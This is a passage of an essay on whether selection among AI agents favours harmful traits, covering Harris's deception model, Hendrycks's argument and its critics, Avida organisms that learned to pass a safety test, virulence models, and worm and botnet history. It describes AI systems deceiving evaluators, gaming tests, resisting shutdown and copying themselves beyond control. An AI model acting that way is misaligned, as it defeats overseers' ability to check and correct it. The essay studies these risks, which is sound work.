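In an invented example, an honest variant has a capability of 1.2 and a fitness of 1.2. A deceptive variant has a capability of 1.0 but gains 0.3 by misleading its evaluators, so its fitness is 1.3. Both copy themselves exactly, and the deceptive variant starts at 1 per cent of the population. The ratio of deceptive to honest copies grows by a factor of 1.3/1.2, or about 1.083, per generation. The deceptive variant makes up half of the population after ln 99 / ln 1.083, or about 57 generations.

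By then, mean capability has fallen from 1.198 to 1.1, while mean fitness has risen from 1.201 to 1.25. Evaluators who looked only at their own scores would see steady improvement. They would also have little early warning, because mean fitness rises by less than 0.0001 in the first generation, by Fisher's theorem.

If a variant with a capability of 1.2 and the same skill at deception appeared later, its fitness would be 1.5. If it started as 1 per cent of the deceptive agents, it would take about 32 generations to make up half of them. Capability would recover, as in Harris's model, but the agents would still be deceptive.

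Harris suggests allocating computing power by automated performance tests instead of human judgement. That would remove the reward for deceiving people, though he accepts that programs might still exploit flaws in the tests, as one agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine did.

### What the model leaves out

Harris calls his model extremely simplified. In it, the programs don't communicate, form coalitions or compete strategically. They don't adjust their designs in response to one another or to what people do, and people don't respond to them. The assumption that programs don't communicate fails for some existing systems, since the agents in the Hugging Face incident did.

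The tree also rules out merging two programs or reusing parts of an earlier one, so it excludes horizontal transfer, which could help a lineage recover from a bad change. In the example with halving steps, a program stuck below 1.5 could get past that limit by copying code from a better branch.

People decide how much computing power each lineage receives. The selection-mutation model and the Price equation apply no matter who or what does the selecting, but Harris's advice on choosing better tests is useful only to people who still control the computers.

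## Would selection favour harmful agents?

The equations for selection apply equally to agents that serve customers well and to agents that steal from them. To predict harm, we also need to know which traits help agents multiply, and who or what decides which traits those are.

### Hendrycks's argument

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) makes the best-known case for expecting harm. It argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both premises are true, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

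Hendrycks argues that AIs will meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. He expects many different agents, because armies, companies and private users will adapt general models to their own purposes. Inheritance, which he calls retention, requires only that a new AI resemble an earlier one, even if a developer trained it from scratch on the same data or imitated a competitor. AIs also differ in how widely they spread, as products do. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers, where people preferred Chrome and Microsoft eventually gave up Internet Explorer for a browser based on the same technology. His argument doesn't require AIs to copy themselves, just as browsers don't.

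Even if AIs meet those conditions, selection may not dominate, because people could still choose exactly which AIs survive. Hendrycks expects competition to weaken that control. In a story he calls speculative, companies check their agents' work carefully at first. After months or years without trouble, they drop the checks to save money, set vaguer tasks and give the agents access to bank accounts. Companies that resist fall behind. Later the agents develop their own successors, and people lose influence over those too. He accepts that coordination on an unprecedented scale could prevent this.

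Hendrycks argues that selection favours selfishness through the rules that companies give their agents. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The two agents behave alike most of the time, but only the second can commit a profitable crime that nobody would detect, so it earns more and other companies copy it. Building a law-abiding agent doesn't solve the problem, because somebody else's agent can outcompete it. Hendrycks also doubts that the mechanisms that lead animals to help relatives or trade favours would make advanced AIs considerate towards people.

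In this example, we don't know how often breaking the law is profitable. If courts or customers usually find out, the law-abiding agent earns more under equally strong competition, and companies copy that one instead.

### Two meanings of "selfish"

Hendrycks calls a trait selfish if it increases an organism's own propagation, often at the expense of others, whether or not the organism intends this. For example, the lancet liver fluke, a parasite of cattle, has no plan, but it makes an infected ant climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat it. By the same definition, an AI that takes over somebody's job has often behaved selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, applies the term even to AIs that help people develop more intelligent but less understandable AIs, because this reduces human control.

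Hendrycks, however, concludes that selfish agents will have no motivation to cooperate with humans. In his story, power-seeking agents deliberately manipulate their supervisors, and others persuade people never to switch them off. These motives and behaviours do not follow from the definition of selfishness. Translation software that replaces translators spreads at their expense, yet it does nothing to stop anyone deleting it. Selection would give agents a drive to survive only where that drive leads to more copies. A company that scraps every agent it catches resisting shutdown selects against resistance, or at least for avoiding detection.

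In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich use cocker spaniels to illustrate how little the reproductive sense establishes. People's fondness for floppy ears is enough to explain why they breed the dogs. One could also say that the spaniels' genes manipulate people into breeding more spaniels by producing floppy ears, but nobody would infer from this that spaniels want to dominate their owners.

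### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich's main objection is that Hendrycks starts with a broad definition of natural selection but predicts results typical of a narrower kind. The broad definition, Lewontin's conditions, covers both wolves and poodles, even though a breeder decides which poodles reproduce. Hendrycks treats this difference as having little theoretical importance. Boudry and Friederich agree that selection occurs in both cases, but they think the difference is crucial to which traits it produces.

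In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), Godfrey-Smith describes evolution by natural selection as a matter of degree. A population's place on the scale depends partly on how accurately its members reproduce, how much their success depends on their own traits rather than luck, and whether small changes in design usually have small effects on fitness. Most computer viruses are a marginal case because they multiply without mutating.

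AI development is also a marginal case of Darwinian evolution in several ways. Engineers replace whole components at once, whereas living things mostly evolve through small changes. Companies borrow one another's ideas, so lines of descent mix. Most importantly, people introduce many of the changes and decide which to keep, with some understanding of what the result will be. Boudry and Friederich think that choosing which changes to keep matters more than introducing them, because a breeder can get the desired animal even from random variation.

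A marginal case can still be dangerous. In Lo and Zhao's model, directed changes made adaptation much faster, and companies could copy a harmful feature from one another as easily as a useful one. Boudry and Friederich's argument about who controls reproduction is more directly relevant to harm.

Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. Dog breeders have often killed aggressive animals or kept them from breeding, and this intense selection has made many dogs meek. AI companies likewise try to weed out systems that deceive or disobey, and they decide which model to release next. But people have also bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AIs that are good at killing. Boudry and Friederich therefore warn against equating "domesticated" with "safe".

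An AI that understood how people were selecting it might pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich answer that only an AI with selfish aims would have a reason to pretend, so the argument circularly assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. They add that a Darwinian version would need deception to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it. The circularity objection applies only to deception that requires a motive. In Harris's model, misleading an evaluator spreads simply because it raises a program's score, though the designers would still have to fail to notice the deception.

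Competition between companies might also produce a result that none of them intends. Boudry and Friederich take this possibility seriously but deny that even a ruthless market amounts to blind selection. They do accept Hendrycks's conclusion for AIs that "go feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing time and money.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry drew a similar distinction. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment, and variants multiply according to how well they spread and persist. The researchers see danger in both scenarios.

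One argument against trusting developers to control AI evolution as breeders control livestock is that the selected traits differ. Breeders selected cattle for traits such as milk yield, which don't affect a farmer's ability to decide which cows reproduce. Developers select AI for intelligence, which could help it deceive people and escape their control.

Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (a version of which appeared in Quillette in May 2026 as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*), replies with the example of chess computers. Programmers have made them stronger for decades, and they now beat every grandmaster, yet they are no harder to control. This is good evidence that skill doesn't automatically bring a wish to escape. But a chess program can only choose moves, whereas developers select agents for their skill at writing code and operating computers. An agent needs the same skills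 to copy itself, so selecting for them makes escape more feasible even if the agent's inclinations don't change.

An AI might not need much intelligence to exploit people. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research points to the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals far more complex than itself. Müller and colleagues ask who was controlling whom when people bred cannabis for a stronger effect. An AI persona that people find hard to give up could spread similarly. Boudry accepts that such products can do harm, as cigarettes do, but attributes the harm to the people who design and sell them.

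The two sides also disagree about who counts as a breeder. Müller and colleagues argue that freely downloadable models are easy to copy and modify, and that users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. A company may select for docility, but a platform may then favour whatever holds people's attention, and criminals may favour whatever gets past filters. Müller and colleagues see this as more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry compares it to medieval farming, in which thousands of people bred crops without a common plan. He expects the varied preferences of AI's many breeders to make it less likely that one selfish type takes over.

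Independent breeders produce different traits only if their preferences differ. Early farmers who never met bred wheat, rice and maize that keep their ripe seeds on the plant, because they all replanted what they managed to harvest. Many independent breeders of AI agents could likewise end up with the same trait if most platforms reward attention. Unlike in an ecosystem of self-copying agents, though, each breeder could still stop copying the result.

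### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry condensed his case into a letter to the journal *PNAS*, which had published the original article. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat, but he did not agree that it was close. Müller and colleagues' main example of research "edging closer" to an ecosystem was the Darwin Gödel Machine. Boudry points out in his essay that people chose the coding tests that determined which of its agents had offspring.

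Müller and colleagues replied that even breeding under human control can go wrong, because developers can judge a complex AI only by how it behaves. Rare catastrophic failures are hard to find that way. If 10,000 test runs produce no catastrophe, the true rate could be as high as about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, an agent that runs a million times a day would fail catastrophically about 300 times.

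Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that breeders worked the same way for thousands of years, choosing dogs by appearance and behaviour without knowing any genetics. The comparison is fair about the ignorance, but a hidden defect in one dog endangers only the people around it, while a hidden defect in a model is present in every copy.

Müller and colleagues also argued that deception gives an AI leverage over people, which it could use to gain further abilities, including the ability to copy itself. Boudry thinks that today's language models only appear to deceive, because they learned from human writing and produce deceptive text where a human character might. Deception in biology must make the deceiver's genes more common, but fooling people does not affect a deployed model's future copies. This criterion is useful, and some systems in development already meet it. Where developers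 keep the versions that score best, a version that fools the scoring gets copied, and one agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine did fool its test.

On policy, Müller and colleagues invoked the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay preventing serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objected that the principle tends to leave out the benefits lost by giving up a technology, and cited opposition to nuclear power as an example. Both sides nevertheless favour banning the release of self-replicating agents.

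They also argued about Müller and colleagues' warning of a "Wuhan moment". Boudry noted that the coronavirus came from a lineage with a very long history of selection for spreading in the wild, which AI systems lack. Müller and colleagues said that their comparison was about known dangers that stricter regulation could have limited. Boudry's observation suggests that a newly feral agent might spread poorly at first, but this offers little reassurance if people have already given it the necessary skills. The Toronto worm had no such history and still spread for up to seven generations.

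### Observations that would separate the two sides

Researchers could test the disagreement about breeding by selecting agents for capability over many generations and checking whether each generation obeys a shutdown command and stays within its permissions. They would have to keep these checks out of the selection criteria, or the agents might evolve to pass them. If obedience declined as capability rose, and ordinary efforts to select for obedience failed to restore it, Müller and colleagues' fears about breeders would look justified. Boudry's confidence in domestication would look justified if developers could keep obedience steady with little effort.

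The other question is whether an ecosystem has already begun to form. Boudry himself says that deception would be truly Darwinian if deceptive agents outcompeted honest ones over many generations and passed the trait on, because deception helped them in the environment where selection takes place. One could look for the same pattern in any trait that makes an agent hard to remove. A strong sign would be a lineage that kept growing after its operators stopped paying for it, and in which such a trait became more common although nobody had chosen it.

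Researchers need records of which agents descend from which to find that pattern and to separate selection from rewriting with the Price equation. Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to keep these records. Nobody has publicly documented a lineage like this, but one could easily go unnoticed without records.

### Parasites and hidden copying in digital organisms

Experiments with much simpler programs show what selection can produce when nobody chooses the survivors. Around 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a protected area of computer memory in which short programs copied themselves. Copying errors introduced variation, and the programs competed for memory and processor time. According to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, the only selection pressure was for rapid copying. Programs became shorter because shorter programs take less time to copy. Some then began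 using other programs' instructions to copy themselves.

These programs were parasites, because they could not reproduce without others. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* describes how hyper-parasites and immune programs then appeared, followed by programs that cooperated. Ray had not specified any of these behaviours. Exploitation spread because it reduced the computation needed for copying, and cooperation arose under the same selection pressure.

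AI agents could become parasites in a similar sense. The Toronto worm's copies on small devices already relied on a model running elsewhere. People designed that arrangement, but a lineage that lost its own model and used other agents' models would be easier to copy, just as Tierra's short programs were. The resemblance is otherwise weak, because Tierra's programs had no language or plans, mutated blindly and lived under an ecosystem's conditions from the start. Its parasites also harmed other programs, not people. Tierra supports the claim that blind selection can produce exploitation, but it provides little evidence about agents whose copying a company controls.

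A case from a later system, Avida, is more relevant to breeders. According to *Digital Evolution*, Chris Adami, a physicist at Caltech, started Avida in the 1990s to run controlled experiments on evolving programs, much as biologists do with bacteria. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) recounts that Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, wanted to study mutations without letting the organisms evolve to copy themselves faster. He had the system measure each new mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and delete any mutant that copied faster than its parent.

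Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers. The organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those numbers, so they looked harmless in the test and copied themselves quickly everywhere else. He then made the test inputs vary as they did in the normal environment. Organisms then evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could still outpace its rivals afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds in the main population.

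Ofria was selecting for slow copying in the test and fast copying outside it, and the organisms evolved to do both. They needed no selfish motive or understanding of the test to do this. The trait also built up over generations before he noticed it, which is what Boudry and Friederich had asked for in a Darwinian account of deception.

An Avida organism could recognise only a few numbers, while a language model can pick up much subtler signs that it is being tested. But Avida's populations went through far more rounds of mutation and testing than any commercial model does. The comparison fits best where developers automatically produce many variants of an agent, discard those that fail a safety test and make new variants from the rest.

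### When harm slows an agent's spread

Neither Tierra nor Avida rewarded harm for its own sake. Boudry makes the same point about viruses in a correction to his essay, where he says that selection acts on how well a virus spreads and that damage to its host matters only if it affects that spread. Damage can help or hinder a program's spread, because taking over more of a computer's processor may let the program send out more copies but also makes the owner more likely to notice and remove it.

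A standard model of disease expresses this trade-off. In it, the reproduction number equals the rate at which an infected host infects others, divided by the total rate at which infections end. Let a be the rate of removal provoked by visible harm, and suppose that other causes, such as routine reinstallation, add a rate of 0.1 per day. Suppose also that harm increases transmission with diminishing returns, at a rate of 2√a new hosts per day. These numbers are invented. The reproduction number is then

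R = 2√a / (0.1 + a).

R peaks where a small increase in a raises transmission and total removal by the same percentage. Transmission is proportional to the square root of a, so a 1 per cent increase in a raises transmission by about half a per cent. It raises total removal by half a per cent only if a makes up half of total removal, so R peaks at a = 0.1.

| Removal provoked by harm (a) | New hosts per day | Average stay (days) | Reproduction number | Growth rate per day when hosts are plentiful |
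|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 9.1 | 1.8 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 0.43 |
| 0.4 | 1.26 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.2 | 0.98 | −0.10 |

Suppose that a computer can carry only one variant at a time and can be infected again after cleaning. The variant at 0.1 spreads until only about 32 per cent of computers are free, when each infection leads to one new infection on average. A variant at either 1 or 0.01 would then infect only about 0.6 new computers per infection and die out. Selection therefore favours moderate harm here, and would make an unusually mild program more harmful.

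Boudry argues that feral AIs would face limits of this kind, because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and viruses often become less lethal. The model supports him for variants that start above the peak, but it assumes that the spreading agent depends on what it harms. An AI agent's hosts are computers, so it could greatly harm people while leaving the computers running.

### Where the restraint fails

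This restraint is absent at the start of an outbreak, when uninfected hosts are plentiful. The transmission rate minus the removal rate, shown in the last column of the table, is highest at a = 1. In a week, one copy of that variant would grow to about 540 copies, while one copy of the variant with a = 0.1 would grow to about 21. The more harmful variant loses only when uninfected hosts become scarce, and by then it may have done most of its damage.

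Delay weakens the restraint too, because an agent can spread before its harm provokes anyone. An agent that infects half a new host per day and faces only the basic removal rate of 0.1 per day infects five hosts on average. If it destroys the machine's files on day 20 and ends its own stay there, the average falls to 4.3. If it waits until day 60, the average is 4.99. A harmless rival that starts at 1 per cent of the population would then need about 1,850 rounds of infection to reach half, or roughly 50 years at ten days per round. Somebody might have written the delayed damage into the agent, or it might have hitchhiked with a useful trait. Selection doesn't create the damage in this example, but it would take decades to remove it.

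If harm stays hidden, selection can favour much more of it. Let h be the total harm, on the same scale as a, and suppose that owners notice only a tenth of it. The removal rate becomes 0.1 + 0.1h, while transmission is still 2√h. The favoured level of harm rises tenfold, from 0.1 to 1, and the favoured variant's reproduction number rises from 3.2 to 10. Selection can also favour more harm when the harm is visible but falls on people who can't remove the program. The owner of a hijacked television box has little reason to clean it if it still plays films, even while it attacks other people's computers.

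Finally, spreading can itself cause harm. Rabies makes many infected animals aggressive, and their bites carry the virus to new hosts. The virus continues to circulate even though it kills nearly every animal that develops symptoms. An agent that pays for its servers by fraud, or gets into them with stolen passwords, harms somebody each time it makes a copy. Even a program that only copies itself can overload a network with its traffic.

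## What the history of computer malware shows

The first worms were meant to be useful. In 1982, John Shoch and Jon Hupp of Xerox wrote five to do harmless chores on a network, such as posting announcements, according to *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and Brown's study of a later outbreak. Such research stopped once people realised how badly a faulty worm could behave. Since then, single outbreaks of self-copying programs have reached hundreds of thousands of computers, compared with 33 in the Toronto experiment, and researchers have measured several of these outbreaks closely.

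Malware, or harmful software, lets us check Lewontin's conditions against real populations. The programs copied themselves in enormous numbers, and some kinds spread far better than others. The source of their heritable differences is less obvious.

### A copying rate set too high

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Morris released a worm onto the internet, which then connected a little over 60,000 computers. In *The Internet Worm Incident*, Spafford (1991) describes how the worm broke into a machine through software flaws and copied itself, and how the copy then tried to infect other machines. Spafford recalls in a later article, *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, that the worm reached thousands of machines and disrupted the network for many days.

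The worm did this damage just by copying itself. According to eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?*, which cites court documents, Morris programmed the worm to check whether each machine already had a copy and move on if the machine reported one. But he worried that administrators would protect their machines by making them report a copy falsely, so he had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time a machine reported one.

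A worm that never copies itself to a machine that reports being infected stops growing once every machine it can reach has one copy. Under Morris's rule, one attempt in seven adds a copy even when the machine is already infected, so growth continues. If every reachable machine is infected and each copy makes one attempt per minute, the number of copies grows by a seventh each minute and doubles about every five minutes. Overload eventually slows the copies too, but by then the machines are barely usable. Rebooting a computer helped only briefly, because other machines soon infected it again.

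Morris had made his worm spread far too aggressively to avoid provoking its removal. Six and a half hours after the release, somebody at Harvard posted a public warning. A less aggressive version might have gone unnoticed for longer, but none could arise because every copy carried the same one-in-seven rule, which left selection no variation to act on.

### Code Red and the shared list

Code Red, the worm that Moore and colleagues studied, came in two versions. On 12 July 2001, the first began exploiting a flaw in Microsoft's web server software, 16 days after Microsoft had published a fix. Each infected machine generated a list of supposedly random internet addresses and tried them in turn. A computer calculates "random" numbers from a starting value, called a seed, and this version always used the same seeds, so every copy searched the same lists in the same order.

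That fault made most of the copies useless. If all machines work at the same speed, the first copy stays furthest along the list, and later copies try only addresses that it has already tried. A thousand copies then find new victims no faster than one, so the population grows at a roughly steady pace instead of doubling. Moore and colleagues saw the fault in their records, because every infected machine tried the same 23 addresses in a large block that they were monitoring.

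At about 10:00 UTC on 19 July, a second version appeared. It was the same program except that its seed varied, so each copy searched a different list and every new copy sped up the search. It infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours, and over 2,000 a minute at its peak. Moore and Shannon (2001), in *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)*, note that it would have infected still more if its author had not programmed it to stop spreading at midnight.

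This is one of the closest things to a controlled experiment in the history of malware, because the two variants entered the same population of machines and used the same flaw, but differed in one trait that all their copies inherited. The first version remained a minor nuisance despite a week's head start. Nobody has established who made the change, but a copying error is unlikely because replacing a fixed number with a varying one requires new instructions that work.

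How smoothly such programs could evolve depends partly on whether small changes in design usually have small effects on fitness, which Godfrey-Smith's scale takes into account. In Code Red, a tiny change had an enormous effect, so a new variant's resemblance to a harmless one is a poor guide to how far it will spread.

The worm's fitness also depended on its environment. It was programmed to resume spreading on 1 August, and it reached about 275,000 machines by midnight. The program had not changed since July, but many owners had since repaired their servers.

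Three days later a worm called CodeRedII began to use the same flaw. It was an entirely new program, which analysts named after a piece of text in its code. It survived a restart, which Code Red did not, and it left a hidden entrance through which others could control the machine. Anyone who judged ancestry by name and target would have wrongly concluded that Code Red had evolved into something more dangerous.

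### Slammer and the cost of speed

The Code Red worm doubled about every 37 minutes. The Slammer worm, which appeared on 25 January 2003, doubled every 8.5 seconds in its first minute, according to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003). At that rate, one copy becomes about 130 in a minute. Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines, most of them within ten minutes, although a patch for the flaw it exploited had been available for about six months.

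The Slammer worm spread quickly because it was only 376 bytes long, short enough to travel in a single packet, the unit in which networks carry data. Code Red had to contact a machine and wait for an answer before it could send itself, but Slammer did not. An infected computer could therefore send out copies as fast as its connection allowed, on average about 4,000 a second during the early phase.

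The worm's own traffic soon slowed its spread. After about three minutes, the copies were together making more than 55 million infection attempts per second, and parts of the internet had run out of capacity. New copies had to share connections with older ones, so they added less and less to the total. More and more attempts also reached machines that were already infected. If the worm had kept up the pace of its first minute, it would have infected 75,000 machines in less than two and a half minutes.

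Slammer carried no destructive instructions either. *Slammer Worm Dissection* (2003), a magazine version of the same study, reports that the worm's traffic crashed network equipment and disrupted a bank's cash machines, as well as data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre in Washington State.

Slammer had a fault much like Code Red's. Its author made two mistakes in the calculation of random addresses, so many copies could each search only part of the internet. But each copy took its starting point from the time since its computer had last started up, so different copies searched different parts and together could reach nearly all of it. These differences helped the worm spread, but selection couldn't act on them because a copy didn't pass its starting point to the next machine.

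### Mirai's rival descendants

Mirai, which appeared in August 2016, comes much closer to a population of competing lineages. It was a botnet, a network of hijacked devices that an operator controls. It got into cameras, video recorders and home routers by trying common passwords, many of them factory defaults, and its operators used the devices to overwhelm websites with traffic. Antonakakis, April and colleagues followed it for seven months in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*.

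Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours, doubling about every 75 minutes at the start. The number of infected devices then stayed between 200,000 and 300,000 through September 2016, peaked briefly at 600,000 at the end of November, and fell to about 100,000 by late February 2017.

At the end of September, Mirai's source code, the version of a program that people read and edit, appeared on a hackers' forum, so anyone could now build their own copy. Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure, which suggests that several operators were running separate botnets. In over a thousand samples of the program, they counted 48 different lists of user names and passwords. They could arrange these lists as a family tree in which the later branches descended from the published list. Mirai also had an older relative, a botnet called BASHLITE,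 which used six user names and 14 passwords, most of which were in Mirai's list.

The Mirai variants competed for devices. When Mirai infected a machine, it shut down competing malware, including other versions of Mirai. The operators also attacked each other, and Mirai attacks targeted 47 of the 484 control server addresses in the study. There was little competition of this kind in the first hours of Code Red, when uninfected machines were plentiful.

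One inherited change clearly helped the malware spread. In late November, some variants began to exploit a flaw in home routers, which raised the total number of infections to its peak. The gain was short-lived, probably because Deutsche Telekom, whose customers owned many of the routers, repaired them soon afterwards.

But variants that changed more did not generally do better. To compare the botnets, Antonakakis and colleagues counted how often devices at one large American internet provider looked up each botnet's control servers. The botnet with the highest count showed no sign of change in its program, while one that quickly added several new passwords ranked nineteenth out of 33. The measure is rough, since a botnet could be large in Brazil and barely appear in American data. Still, although the programs varied a lot, much of the difference in success must have come from other factors,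 such as timing or the operator's skill.

Mirai also passed on its traits in an unusual way. An infected device reported a vulnerable address to a server, and a separate program then installed a fresh copy there, rather than a copy of the one on the infected device. If a random change had helped one camera's copy spread, no other device would have inherited it. A change lasted only if an operator made it in the version from which all the new copies came. Mirai was therefore an example of the breeder scenario, with dozens of operators competing for the same vulnerable devices and taking over devices that others had infected.

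### Old versions that stayed

The developers of Conficker, a worm that attacked Windows computers from November 2008, changed it in direct response to defenders. Infected machines looked for new instructions at 250 web addresses a day, which the worm calculated from the date. Defenders worked out the list and registered the addresses first. The developers then released a version that calculated 50,000 possible addresses a day, giving defenders far more to register and watch.

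Conficker's developers released the last of its five main versions in April 2009. The worm adapted only while they were working on it, but it needed no further changes to persist for years on large numbers of neglected computers.

There are still many neglected machines to infect. In 2025 the Kimwolf botnet, made up mostly of cheap TV boxes, included more than 1.8 million Android devices, according to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*. That is three times Mirai's peak. Kimwolf briefly ranked above Google on a chart of top websites, presumably because so many devices kept contacting its servers.

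Counting internet addresses can overstate a botnet's size, because home connections change their addresses and one camera can be counted dozens of times. Mirai's attempts to spread came from 55.4 million addresses over seven months, although the botnet never had many more than 600,000 devices at once. Kimwolf could therefore have been more or less than three times the size of Mirai, depending on how its devices were counted.

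Smith (2014), in *Malware "Ecology" Viewed as Ecological Succession*, compares 25 years of malware to what happens on cleared land, where grasses give way to shrubs and shrubs to trees. He attributes the sequence to changes in computing, competition between malicious programs and the contest with antivirus software. The comparison fits well because the trees grow from seeds that come from elsewhere and don't descend from the grasses they replace. CodeRedII likewise followed Code Red without descending from it, and happened to suit the same environment. A sequence of ever more capable malware can therefore look like evolution even if programmers write most of the new kinds themselves.

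### Changes that nobody designed

There are exceptions, in which a malicious program changed by accident and the changed version kept copying itself. *Darwin Inside the Machines* (Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami, 2011) collects several.

In one case, random damage altered a copy of CIH, a virus that infected Windows 95 programs. (A virus, unlike a worm, inserts itself into other programs or documents.) The damaged part wasn't needed for reproduction, so the virus still copied itself, but most antivirus scanners no longer recognised it. This one change meets all of Lewontin's conditions. The difference arose by chance, the copies inherited it, and it was probably an advantage on computers with scanners. Iliopoulos and colleagues don't say how far the new variant spread, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

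A fault in Microsoft Word did the same thing on a much larger scale. Macro viruses are stored in documents and written in the programming language that Word uses to automate tasks. The fault corrupted some of them at random, producing thousands of new variants. Many of these still worked because the original viruses included an instruction to continue after an error. As long as the command that copied the virus survived, the rest of the code could be corrupted.

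A macro virus that ignored its own errors could survive damage to most of its text, whereas Hintze's models could survive mistakes only in the comments of their genome.

Separate programs also combined by accident, a form of horizontal transfer. A virus called Pinfi infected worms, as it did other program files, and the worms carried it to new machines. Security software sometimes failed to recognise the infected worms, so the combination helped both spread. Macro viruses that infected the same document could end up with their code mixed together.

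The altered CIH looked different to a scanner but did exactly what its parent did. The corrupted macro viruses had mostly lost abilities. Pinfi came closest to gaining a new ability when it acquired a new means of travel, but people had already written both parts. These accidents show that malware can vary, and pass the variation on, without an author. In none of these cases did one useful accident build on another.

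### Could malware evolve unaided?

Iliopoulos and colleagues asked why such cases had led no further. They estimate that attackers created over 700,000 new malicious programs in 2007, all written by people, as far as anyone knew. Many viruses at the time disguised themselves by changing how their code looked with every copy, but the code still did the same things. A defence that recognises a program by what it does can therefore stop all the disguised copies.

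They conclude that these copies don't differ in fitness. That is slightly too strong, since a copy with a lucky disguise will last longer on a computer whose scanner detects malware by its appearance. But its offspring get new disguises, so they don't inherit the advantage. The altered CIH was different because its copies kept the change.

The greater obstacle is that ordinary programs break easily. In the machine code of common computers, only a fraction of a per cent of random changes leave a program working. Experiments with digital organisms suggest that evolution works best when between 10 and 40 per cent of mutations do no harm, because useful mutations are rare and a lineage has to survive many useless ones before a useful one occurs. Avida's designers made its programming language tolerate change.

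Iliopoulos and colleagues suggest that a virus could avoid the problem by borrowing whole pieces of working software from its surroundings, much as bacteria take up each other's genes. Because a borrowed piece already works, adding it is less likely to break the virus than scrambling the virus's own code. The proposal was theoretical, and they did not build such a program. Earlier, in a 1994 review, Eugene Spafford had found no self-evolving viruses and dismissed the idea as too daunting, partly because the program might have to be larger than the operating system.

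Iliopoulos and colleagues also address the objection that evolution takes too long. They note that a laboratory population of the bacterium *E. coli* gained the ability to feed on a new substance after about 31,500 generations, and argue that a computer virus could go through that many within weeks. The measured outbreaks in the table allow a rough check of this claim, counting each doubling as one generation.

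| Outbreak | Early doubling time | Time for 31,500 generations | Doublings from one machine to the largest number reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 8.5 seconds | 3 days | 16 |
| Code Red, second version | 37 minutes | 2.2 years | 18 |
| Mirai | 75 minutes | 4.5 years | 19 |

Only Slammer was fast enough, and it ran out of machines to infect after about 16 doublings. Once a worm has infected every machine it can, it produces new generations only when someone cleans a machine and another copy reinfects it. Rapid growth therefore leaves much less time for evolution than one would expect from the doubling times. A slow, persistent botnet whose devices repeatedly lose the infection and catch it again would go through more generations than an outbreak that runs out of hosts in ten minutes.

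Bacteria may also be a misleading standard, since useful changes don't always need thousands of generations. Code Red needed only one generation, but it needed the right change, which random damage to machine code would almost never have produced.

Iliopoulos and colleagues think an evolving computer virus could be disastrous, but they also consider it entirely possible that evolution would mostly lead to harmless forms, as it often does in biology. The harmless outcome is less likely for a program like Mirai, because its attacks hurt people who had no way to remove it.

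### What an AI author would change

A language model removes the obstacle of fragile code because it can rewrite a program so that it still runs, and can read the error message and try again if the program fails. A language model also fits Spafford's description of something larger than an operating system. Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself in Palisade's tests, is about 140 million times the size of Slammer.

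*What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports a more sober view from Michael Bailey, a co-author of the Mirai study. Bailey expects AI to change the economics of attacks without introducing new kinds of attack. Mirai also adapted to new devices, but people had to make the changes.

The history of malware mostly supports him on the kinds of attack worms use. Code Red and Slammer exploited flaws that already had patches, and Mirai used passwords that owners had never changed. The Toronto worm spread through its network in similar ways. If AI-driven worms continue to rely on such weaknesses, patches and better passwords will stop them too.

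However, his point about costs has larger consequences than it may seem. In all the major outbreaks, people supplied the changes that mattered, and their time was limited. The first version of Code Red kept searching its useless list for a week before the corrected version appeared. The Toronto worm, by contrast, repaired its own code during the experiment. Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic warns of AI models spreading across internet* (2026) reports that Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, finds this ability to improvise worrying.

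Changes that take less effort to make aren't necessarily better. Mirai's operators produced dozens of password lists, and the group that revised its list fastest remained small. An AI author would have to judge which changes help, or make enough of them for selection to favor the helpful ones. Selection could do this only if the copies inherited their changes from one another. In a botnet built like Mirai, where every device gets its program from a central server, an AI would take over the operator's job, and the operator could still switch it off.

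Conficker stopped changing when its developers stopped releasing new versions. A worm that carries its own model and edits its own code could change with each copy, without its developers, for as long as it had machines able to run the model.

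## How fast a harmful variant could spread

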